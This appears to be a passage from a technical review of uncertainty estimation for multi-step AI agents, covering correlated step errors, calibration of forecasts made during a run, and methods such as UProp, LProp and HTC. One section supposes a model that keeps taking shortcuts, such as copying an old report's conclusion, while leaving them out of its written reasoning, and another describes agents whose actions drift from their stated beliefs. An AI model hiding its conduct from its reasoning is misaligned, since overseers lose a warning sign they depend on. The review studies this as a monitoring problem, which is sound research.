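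Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated product. An agent takes two steps, and the run succeeds only if both do. Both steps succeed if a single fair coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run's true success rate is 0.5.

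Now suppose that the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, so 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated for each. The product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

### Adding the correlation

For two steps, the missing term is easy to derive. Write 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates. The covariance of the two outcomes is the chance that both steps succeed minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of each outcome is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

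P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 with a correlation of 1, and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 with a correlation of −1. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of joint success from 81% to 83.7%. However the two steps depend on each other, that chance must lie between 80% (from the union bound) and 90% (the success rate of either step alone).

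*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the lowest step confidence as one of its scores for a whole run, on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its most uncertain step. If the steps are calibrated and all of them must succeed, the run's chance of success can't be higher than this score. It equals the score only if the other steps never fail when the weakest one succeeds.

### Multiplying conditional success rates

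With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the result. An exact product still exists, but it uses conditional probabilities:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to write an inspection report for each weld, and a report is correct only if every step succeeds. For 80% of the welds, the records are clear and each step succeeds 98% of the time. The other 20% have badly scanned records, and each step succeeds only 58% of the time. For any given weld, the steps succeed or fail independently. Over all the welds, each step succeeds 90% of the time, so a stated confidence of 0.9 is calibrated at every step. Multiplying the ten confidences gives a 35% chance that a report is correct, but 65% of the reports are correct.

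The steps' outcomes are correlated because they all depend on the quality of the scan. If step 1 succeeds, the records are more likely to be clear, which raises the success rate of step 2 to 93%. After nine successes, step 10 succeeds 98% of the time. Multiplying the ten conditional rates, which range from 90% to 98%, gives the correct probability that all ten steps succeed, 65%.

A better confidence signal would also solve the problem. If the model's confidence at each step were 0.98 for clear records and 0.58 for bad scans, it would still be calibrated at every step, and multiplying across the chain would give the correct results of 82% for clear records and 0.4% for bad scans. Treating a shared cause as a separate input, as JCGM advises, has the same effect on numerical errors.

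In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance that a step fails given that every earlier step succeeded. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord dropped the hypothesis after later analyses found that hazards fall as tasks get longer. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within any one of them. For the weld reports, the hazard falls from 10% to 2% only because the agent has usually already failed on the bad scans.

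### How far off can the product be?

Proposition 2 in Lin and colleagues limits the gap between the product of the steps' overall success rates and the true success rate of the chain. For each step, one takes the difference between its success rate after a faultless start and its overall success rate. The gap can't be larger than the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. For step k, the difference is

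ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

Here pₖ is the overall success rate of step k, Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between step k succeeding and all earlier steps succeeding. The last square root grows as Rₖ₋₁ falls, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a run.

For the weld reports, the limit soon becomes loose:

| Number of steps | Product of step success rates | True success rate | Largest gap the limit allows |
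|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 8 percentage points |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 59 percentage points |
| 20 | 12% | 53% | 139 percentage points |

At 20 steps the limit is useless because it is at least 100 percentage points, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. In Lin and colleagues' example of 20 steps, each with a conditional success rate of 90%, the limit becomes useless once the correlation reaches about 0.13. Engineers also need labelled runs to estimate the correlations, and long faultless runs may be rare.

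### Steps in series and redundant checks

Positive correlation makes the product too pessimistic if every step must succeed, but too optimistic if harm requires several failures at once. Suppose two automated checks look for cracks in the same weld, each misses 1% of cracks, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. The two-step formula applies to misses too, so the chance that both checks miss a crack is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31%. This is about 30 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

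| Structure | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps in series, where either failure causes harm | 1.99% | 1.69% |
| Two redundant checks, where only a joint failure causes harm | 0.01% | 0.31% |

The correlation lowers the failure rate of the series by 0.3 percentage points and raises that of the redundant checks by the same amount. This is a small correction for the series, but it accounts for nearly all of the redundant checks' risk. An assessor should therefore worry much more about assuming that two safeguards fail independently than about assuming the same of two necessary steps.

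When every step must succeed, positively correlated errors make a chain more likely to succeed than the product of its step success rates implies. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites such errors as a reason to expect success to fall faster on long tasks, since "a confused agent tends to stay confused". That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the run has already failed at the first error and later errors make no difference. In tests of step-by-step reasoning, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found errors in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. Only the first rate affects the chance of a faultless run. If both rates stayed constant, 53% of 20-step runs would be faultless, compared with the 51% given by multiplying the overall step success rates.

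In the extreme case, redundant checks always fail together and protect no better than a single check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

Experiments show that the errors of real checks are partly correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. A replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial common failures, although the agents used 23 different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated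 between models that are accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing one checker with a more accurate model may therefore lower that checker's miss rate but make its errors more correlated with those of the other checkers.

Using a different type of checker doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors when grading the same work, and that using one after the other brought only small gains. Engineers can measure the correlation by running both checks on the same known cracks and counting how many both miss. But to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.01%, they would need to test about 30,000 cracks with no joint misses.

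### Step confidence and dependence in experiments

Engineers usually have the model's stated confidences rather than the steps' true success rates. Their product can be wrong because the confidences are wrong, because the steps depend on each other, or both. Lin and colleagues measured the two errors separately by giving a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, chains of four unrelated questions. In one version, the model answered four maths problems within the same conversation:

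| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences, on average | 0.840 |
| Product of the steps' actual success rates | 0.372 |
| Share of chains with all four answers right | 0.420 |

Overconfidence in single answers raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence between steps lowered it by only 0.048. Better calibration of the steps would have removed most of the error here. However, the questions were deliberately unrelated, so the shared conversation was the only link between steps and dependence could hardly have been strong.

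Dependence can be much stronger when an agent acts on an environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. In the domains with a label for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Part of this increase may come from hard tasks, in which many steps go wrong, rather than from one error causing the next. In the weld-report example, a step is five times as likely to fail after a failure, even though no step influences another.

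Lin and colleagues separated these two effects in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do tasks such as finding and moving objects. The agents played each of 134 games several times, with up to 50 steps per run, so the researchers could compare runs of equal difficulty. A step counted as correct if it didn't increase the distance to the goal, as calculated by a built-in planner.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between a correct step and a faultless start was 0.079 across all games but only 0.035 within the same game. The correlation within games rose to 0.395 when a step counted as correct only if it reduced the distance to the goal. By the original definition, 62% of runs that lasted 20 steps had no wrong step, while the product of the step success rates was 49%. At 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%. The product underestimated the share of faultless runs at both lengths, as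 the theory predicts for positive correlation. Proposition 2 allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points at 20 steps and 76 at 50.

### Late overconfidence and the step count

To test forecasts made during a run, Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE:

1. At chosen points in every run, the model states the probability that the run will succeed.
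2. The researchers sort all these forecasts into bins by size, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on.
3. In each bin, they take the gap between the average forecast and the share of forecasts that came from successful runs, ignoring its sign.
4. They average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts.

Lower values of the measure are better. It pools forecasts from different points in a run, so overconfidence at one point can cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from more than one article. The model could take up to six steps, each either a search or an answer.

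| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

The 954 forecasts average only about one percentage point above the actual success rate. By step, however, they go from 17 points too low to 32 points too high. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going at step 6 mostly fail, and the forecasts don't fall far enough to reflect this.

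Recalibrating all the forecasts with a single correction curve lowered the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the forecasts at steps 4 to 6 were still 26 to 41 points too high. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap at each stage of the run, with its sign and the number of runs used to calculate it.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its forecasts were too high at every step and its TC-ECE was 0.248.

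The comparison on the longer ALFWorld runs includes a simple baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 1 to 10 | −12 points | +30 points |
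| Forecast minus actual success rate, steps 41 to 50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| TC-ECE, agent's forecast | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| TC-ECE, step count | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Ranking score, agent's forecast | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Ranking score, step count | 0.755 | 0.768 |

The step count did better on every measure. Its formula had the advantage of being fitted to other runs of the same experiment, so the researchers also fitted a correction to the agents' forecasts. The correction brought the forecasts' TC-ECE, but not their ranking scores, close to the step count's. Before correction, the Llama forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, because higher forecasts more often came from runs that failed. After correction, they had a TC-ECE below 0.001 and a ranking score of 0.498, because the correction had made them nearly constant, like the crack detector that gives every weld a 10% chance of being cracked.

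On the same ALFWorld runs, both models' stated confidence in single actions was instead too low at every stage. In Qwen3.5-9B's last ten steps, it was 31 points too low, while the forecasts of final success were 42 points too high. Checking only one of these signals would have given a misleading impression of the other.

The step count doesn't always rank runs better than an agent's forecasts do. On HotpotQA, where most runs were about equally long, Gemini's forecasts did better, and with Qwen2.5-32B there was no clear difference. The long runs also involved only two small models in one simulated household. Late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task, but engineers would need to test their own agent to find out whether its forecasts add anything to the step count.

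### Retries and recovery

The products above assume that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, which was not true in ALFWorld. Of the 512 Qwen3.5-9B runs, 201 included a wrong step, and about 20 of those still succeeded. Based on the published rates, about 68 of the other 311 runs failed without a wrong step, because an action that makes no progress counts as correct and the agent can run out of steps.

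An answer can also be inadequate even when every step of its reasoning is sound. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examined 2,598 answers to multi-step reasoning questions. Every step was sound in 2,059 of them, but 145 of these were still inadequate because the reasoning did not match the question or the final answer did not follow from the reasoning.

One could instead count a step as correct only if the run can still succeed after it. By definition, a run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct. But nobody can observe during the run whether success is still possible, and estimating this is as hard as forecasting the final result.

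How often agents recover depends on the task. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents went on to succeed after a first mistake in 30.5% of cases and never detected it in 38.5%. Software agents often recovered because their environment gave them detailed feedback, while computer-use agents noticed errors but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that 39 to 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks included an error that the agent noticed and repaired. This percentage covers only successful runs, so it can be high even if most runs with errors fail.

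An agent may also recover from an error too late to finish the task. In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs with a wrong step, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, as measured by the planner. But only 8 to 10% of the runs with a wrong step succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used for repairs, although harder games could also cause both more errors and more failures.

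Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery can matter. An agent is in a clean state, a contaminated state or a failed state that it can't leave. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% avoid failure. The chance of making no error in 100 steps is 5% in both versions, so multiplying the step success rates gives the same result for both.

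Retries add redundancy because the step fails only if every attempt fails. If failures are positively correlated, the usual calculation, which assumes independence, is too optimistic. If one attempt fails 10% of the time, two independent attempts both fail 1% of the time. In the weld reports, a bad scan affects both attempts, so both fail 3.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite results for an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

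A retry also helps only if the agent detects that the step failed, and it can do harm if the step had succeeded. For example, a payment may go through while the confirmation gets lost. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials.

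## How can uncertainty be tracked through a language model's reasoning and actions?

An agent that writes weld reports searches for records, reads them, draws conclusions and calls other software. None of these steps comes with a standard deviation, so engineers have to get a measure of uncertainty from the language model. They also need a rule for combining the uncertainties of the steps, because a chain can be miscalibrated even if each step is calibrated. Researchers have proposed several rules since 2024 and tested them mostly on short question-answering tasks with small or older models.

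### Signals at a single step

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote. Long sentences have low probabilities because they contain many tokens, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This average measures how predictable the wording was rather than how likely the statement is to be true.

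Another signal is agreement between repeated samples. Engineers ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose ten sampled answers about the cause of a crack are all worded differently, but six mean fatigue, three mean corrosion and one means that the evidence is unclear. Treating all ten as different gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers, but grouping them by meaning gives 1.3 bits.

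The model can also state its confidence. This works even when the supplier hides the token probabilities, but stated confidence can be far too high or too low. Lin and colleagues add that an agent has one level of confidence that it needs a tool and another in its final answer, and one can be too high while the other is too low, so a single correction may not fix both.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on agents built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives each signal's ranking score (AUROC) for telling wrong answers from right ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Besides HotpotQA, it covers StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

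| Signal | Runs of the agent | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Trained reader | 1, plus sampled runs | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The trained reader is a small network that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong. It uses token statistics and the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. It requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

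All these signals describe the model, so a tool can fail without affecting them. If a database returns last year's record for a weld instead of the current one, the model may read it correctly and confidently every time.

### Weighting steps by situation

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties of all the steps into one score:

U = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Here N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from token probabilities, and Wᵢ is a weight that rises when the agent seems to be going off course. To set the weights, the method calculates two distances at each step, one between the question and the agent's work so far, and one between the agent's latest action and the response to it. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of observations, then estimates whether the run is on track, moderately off track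 or far off track. People must label example steps by hand to train this model. After training, the method needs only one run of the agent.

The researchers tested agents built on Llama 3 (in two sizes) and GPT-4o on HotpotQA, StrategyQA and the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU. SAUP separated wrong answers from right ones better than every single-step signal in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.63 to 0.81. Its lead over the best single-step signal ranged from 0.006 for GPT-4o on HotpotQA to 0.19 for the smaller Llama on StrategyQA. In the latter case, removing the weights from the formula lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.58. The hand labels contributed much less, since a version that used the distances directly as weights scored within about 0.03 of the trained version in every combination.

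Because the formula takes an average, uncertainty does not accumulate over a run. If one step has a weighted uncertainty of 3 and all the others have 0.5, the score is 1.4 for a run of 5 steps but 0.8 for a run of 20. The longer run gets the lower score even though it contains the same uncertain step and more opportunities to fail.

### Uncertainty that a step inherits

An agent can be sure of its answer only because it has already settled on one of several possible records. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty that it inherits:

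H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The left side is the entropy of decision t over all the ways the run could have gone. The first term on the right, which Duan and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, is the average entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second, which they call extrinsic uncertainty, is the mutual information between decision t and the earlier decisions, or how much knowing those decisions reduces the entropy on average.

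Suppose an agent has to say whether a weld needs repair. It first picks one of two inspection records and then answers.

| Record | How often the agent picks it | Then answers "repair" | Then answers "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 10% |

1. The first decision has nothing to inherit. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits.
2. Once the agent has picked a record, its answers split 90/10 one way or the other. The intrinsic uncertainty of the answer is therefore 0.47 bits.
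3. Over all possible runs, the agent answers "repair" in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of cases. The total uncertainty of the answer is the entropy of a 26/74 split, or 0.83 bits.
4. The difference of 0.36 bits is the inherited uncertainty.

An engineer who sampled only the last step of one run would find 0.47 bits of uncertainty and miss the inherited uncertainty, which averages 0.36 bits over runs. A run through record A inherits 0.12 bits and a run through record B inherits 1.32 bits, because the answers after B differ much more from the overall 26/74 split.

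The exact calculation requires knowing what the agent would have done after every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp therefore approximates it. It runs the agent ten times and samples ten decisions at every step, so a five-step task takes about 500 sampled decisions. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled earlier decisions differ from the one the agent took. The estimate does not account for whether those alternatives would have changed the answer. For example, if records A and B contained the same information, the true inherited uncertainty would be zero, but UProp's estimate would not change.

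The final score is also hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty. To make runs of different lengths comparable, Duan and colleagues add one to each step's ratio of inherited to intrinsic uncertainty, sum the results over all steps, and divide the total uncertainty by that sum. With the exact values from the example, the total is 0.72 + 0.47 + 0.36 = 1.55 bits, the divisor is 2.76 and the score is 0.56. Without any inherited uncertainty, the score would be (0.72 + 0.47)/2 = 0.60, so including inherited uncertainty lowers the score. In general, the score is a weighted harmonic mean of the steps' intrinsic uncertainties, and inherited uncertainty only changes the weights.

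These weights still seem to help with ranking. Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on StrategyQA and on tasks that require typing Linux commands. UProp beat the step-averaged versions of seven single-step signals in eight of the ten model-task combinations. Its average ranking score on the Linux tasks was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best of the other signals. On StrategyQA, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Removing the inherited part lowered the scores on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07.

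### Several agents

In a system of several agents, one agent may receive messages from many others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, draw such a run as a graph, with an arrow from every message to each later message that uses it. They then calculate the error probability r of each message from those that feed into it:

r = 1 − (1 − u) Π (1 − αₚrₚ)

Here u is the chance that the agent makes a new error, rₚ is the error probability of incoming message p, and αₚ is the chance that the agent accepts message p if that message is wrong. The product runs over all incoming messages. The method estimates u from the agent's stated confidence or its token probabilities, and αₚ by asking each agent how much it relied on each message. The calculation needs only one run of the system and no training.

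One of the paper's cases concerns four painters who each work 3/8 of a day for three weeks. The question asks for the hours per painter, which is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, and a third answered 189. A fourth agent, the summariser, followed the two that were wrong:

| Agent | Error probability | Summariser's acceptance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
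| Science | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Code (correct) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summariser's own uncertainty was 0.10, but the rule gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469, which is a much better warning.

The rule assumes that errors in incoming messages are independent of one another and of the agent's own errors. This assumption fails when messages come from the same source. Suppose a planner is wrong 20% of the time, two agents copy its plan without adding errors, and a fourth agent accepts both copies. The rule gives an error probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%, but the true figure is 20%, since both copies are wrong in the same cases.

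Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents, built on Qwen3 or Gemma 3 models, on school mathematics, medical exam questions and programming. The rule improved the ranking of wrong final answers by a median of 7% compared with using the last agent's uncertainty alone. But for one arrangement of agents on the mathematics questions, it lowered Gemma 3's ranking score from 0.54 to 0.50 when the method used token probabilities.

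The acceptance scores account for little of the improvement. With Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence on the mathematics questions, stated confidence alone had a ranking score of 0.51. The rule raised this to 0.67 with every αₚ set to 1 and to 0.68 with the reported values. When αₚ is 1, the rule for agents in sequence simply multiplies their chances of making no new error. The acceptance scores did track whether agents repeated an error, however. When the incoming message was wrong, agents repeated its error in 5% of cases with the lowest acceptance scores and in 97% of those with the highest.

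### Carrying the alternatives

The previous methods all reduce a step's uncertainty to a single number. If one agent passes on the diagnosis "fatigue" with an uncertainty of 0.3, the next agent isn't told that the alternative was corrosion. LProp instead passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and 64 other numbers. These numbers are derived from the model's hidden states and describe how the first agent's evidence bears on that candidate.

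When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the list. For multiple-choice and open questions, the update has two stages:

1. It takes a weighted average of the inherited probabilities and those that the new evidence suggests.
2. It multiplies each result by exp(ρ), where ρ is a correction for that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the inherited probabilities are 0.7 for fatigue and 0.3 for corrosion, and those based on a new laboratory report are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.45 and 0.55. If the network has learned to give this kind of report extra weight and sets ρ to 0.5 for corrosion and 0 for fatigue, the final probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67. The second agent can therefore change the diagnosis from fatigue to corrosion, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.33. For yes-or-no questions, LProp skips the averaging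 and applies only the corrections.

Shi and colleagues tested this by splitting the evidence for each question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the first agent read the opening third of a passage. The second agent saw the candidate list but not the opening third, and received the rest of the passage in two parts. The other tasks were StrategyQA, HotpotQA and the mathematics questions from MMLU, and the models were Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B. LProp had the best ranking score in all eight combinations of task and model, from 0.62 to 0.85, and the most accurate answers. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it answered 83% correctly, against 79% for the best baseline. It used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. In further tests with Qwen3-8B, passing on the full list gave more correct answers than passing on only the probabilities or a short text summary.

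When Shi and colleagues compared LProp with SAUP and UProp, the latter two did much worse than in their own papers. On StrategyQA, SAUP scored 0.51 with both models and UProp scored 0.46 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. On the mathematics questions with Mistral, both scored below 0.5. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues added a step in which the agent saw its uncertainty score and could reconsider. The score may then describe an answer that the agent has since changed. The comparison also favours LProp because it learned from 512 to 4,096 labelled questions per task, while UProp and the version of SAUP in this test had no such training. The results show that the rankings of SAUP and UProp may not hold when the model and procedure change.

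LProp can't recover an answer that is missing from its list of candidates, which on HotpotQA come from four sampled answers. An "other" category can hold the remaining probability, but the agent cannot choose it. LProp also needs the model's hidden states, which most commercial suppliers don't provide.

### Learning from complete runs

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method that learns from labelled runs which patterns indicate failure. HTC calculates 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, including the number of steps, how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and characteristics of the first and last steps. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability that the run succeeded. HTC gave good results with as few as 100 to 400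 training runs, and one version drops features that don't help.

They tested it on eight benchmarks. The table shows how the version with fewer features performed on two of them, GPQA (difficult science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The baseline is the average token probability in the last step, corrected with a standard method called temperature scaling.

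| | GPQA, baseline | GPQA, HTC | Last Exam, baseline | Last Exam, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| Ranking score | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC made the probabilities far more accurate but hardly improved the ranking of runs. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which runs had succeeded, and it disagreed with human experts in 5 to 10% of the cases checked. The calibration error of 0.031 is smaller than that disagreement rate, so it partly measures how well HTC predicts the model's verdicts.

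The methods differ in what they demand from the engineers:

| Method | Runs of the system | Access to the model | Labelled data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 1 | Token probabilities | Steps labelled by hand, though one version needs none | Score |
| UProp | 10, with 10 samples per step | Token probabilities | None | Score |
| PropUQ-MAS | 1 | Stated confidence or token probabilities | None | Estimated error probability for every message |
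| LProp | 1, plus sampled answers for open questions | Hidden states | Questions with known answers | Probability for every candidate answer |
| HTC | 1, after it has finished | Token probabilities | A few hundred complete runs | Probability of success |

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

A ranking score depends only on the order of the results. If someone halved every probability that HTC produced, the ranking score would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. This can also happen when HTC is applied to questions unlike those it was trained on. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained one version of HTC on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its ranking score was 0.645, almost the same as the 0.644 of a version trained on the exam itself. But its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the version trained on the exam,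 so its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points on average.

Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. A general version trained on seven benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. That was lower than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA, but the general version's ranking score was also lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.69. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trade-off, in which confidence scores that are well calibrated overall often do poorly at separating right from wrong lines of reasoning on a single question.

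A ranking is enough to choose which tenth of the weld reports a person should check. But to claim that fewer than 1% of the unchecked reports are wrong, the engineers need calibrated probabilities or a direct count of the errors. The SAUP and UProp papers report only results that depend on ranking. Liu and colleagues do the same, although their rule produces something that looks like a probability. Shi and colleagues report how accurate the answers are with LProp and how well LProp ranks them, but not whether its final probabilities are calibrated.

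Lin and colleagues warn that a method may rank runs well only because it measures their length, since failed runs are often longer and many propagated scores depend on the number of steps. They recommend comparing each method with a forecast based on the step count, which did better than the agents' own forecasts on long household tasks. Their experiments didn't include SAUP, UProp or HTC.

### Reasoning that omits what mattered

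Several of these methods use an agent's written reasoning. SAUP compares that reasoning with the results of the agent's actions, and HTC uses the token probabilities of the reasoning. These methods assume that the text reflects what led to the answer.

Training could weaken that link. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying last year's conclusion into a new weld report. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. In the second case, anyone who estimates uncertainty from the written reasoning loses a warning sign.

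An agent's words and actions can also diverge during a run. Lin and colleagues describe research on long tasks in which an agent's choices gradually stopped matching its stated beliefs, so confidence in the beliefs no longer applied to the actions. One proposed remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of beliefs and actions separately and treat a growing difference as a warning. The software around the model can cause the same problem, so engineers need to repeat the test when they change that software. Some claims are easier to check directly. For example, if a weld report cites an inspection record, engineers can check the system's log to see whether the agent opened it.

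### Agreement that adds no evidence

Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all three answer "yes", each vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4. The odds become 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the agents always make the same errors, the same three votes give a probability of only 80%, because the second and third add no information.

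Like redundant checks, agents that share a model, training data or search results tend to make the same errors. An agent that sends a confident but wrong message early can also persuade the others. In the question about the painters, a majority vote would have chosen 47.25. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages. It discounts votes that depended on those messages, which gives an effective number of independent votes. This accounts for the influence of messages, but agents that never communicate can still share a misconception from training. For the same reason, semantic entropy can be zero when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

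In PropUQ-MAS, an additional message can never lower the calculated error probability, even when it comes from an agent that has confirmed the answer with separate evidence.

### One belief for the whole system

In principle, every component could report a posterior distribution. The search tool would give probabilities for which record is current, the language model would give probabilities for the possible diagnoses, and later components would combine them using Bayes's rule. Ordinary language models don't provide these posteriors, and token probabilities are not a substitute.

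*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) proposes the less demanding approach of tracking probabilities in the orchestrator, the software that decides which model or tool acts next. The orchestrator keeps a probability distribution over a few quantities that matter for the decision, such as whether a report is correct. It treats the outputs of models and tools as observations, so those components don't have to be Bayesian. It then compares the expected value of answering, gathering more evidence or handing the case to a person, taking into account the resources needed to gather evidence.

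Suppose the orchestrator gives a weld report a 70% chance of being correct. A checker approves 95% of correct reports and 40% of wrong ones. If it approves this one, the odds rise from 7:3 by a factor of 0.95/0.40, and the probability becomes 85%. If the orchestrator runs the same checker again and counts a second approval as independent evidence, the probability rises to 93%. But if the checker always repeats its verdict, the second approval adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 85%. The paper proposes a reliability parameter for each source, which limits how much weak or biased evidence can change the result. The orchestrator would learn these parameters from cases with known outcomes.

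Few agent systems use Bayesian methods so far. Of the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues classified, one each covered Bayesian or ensemble methods for planning, tool use, memory and multi-step reasoning, two covered them for systems of several agents, and five covered them for retrieval. Lin and colleagues also describe a Bayesian network that monitors the stages of agents that retrieve documents. The stages supply only signals, such as disagreement between samples, which the network combines to calculate the posterior probability that each stage is at fault.

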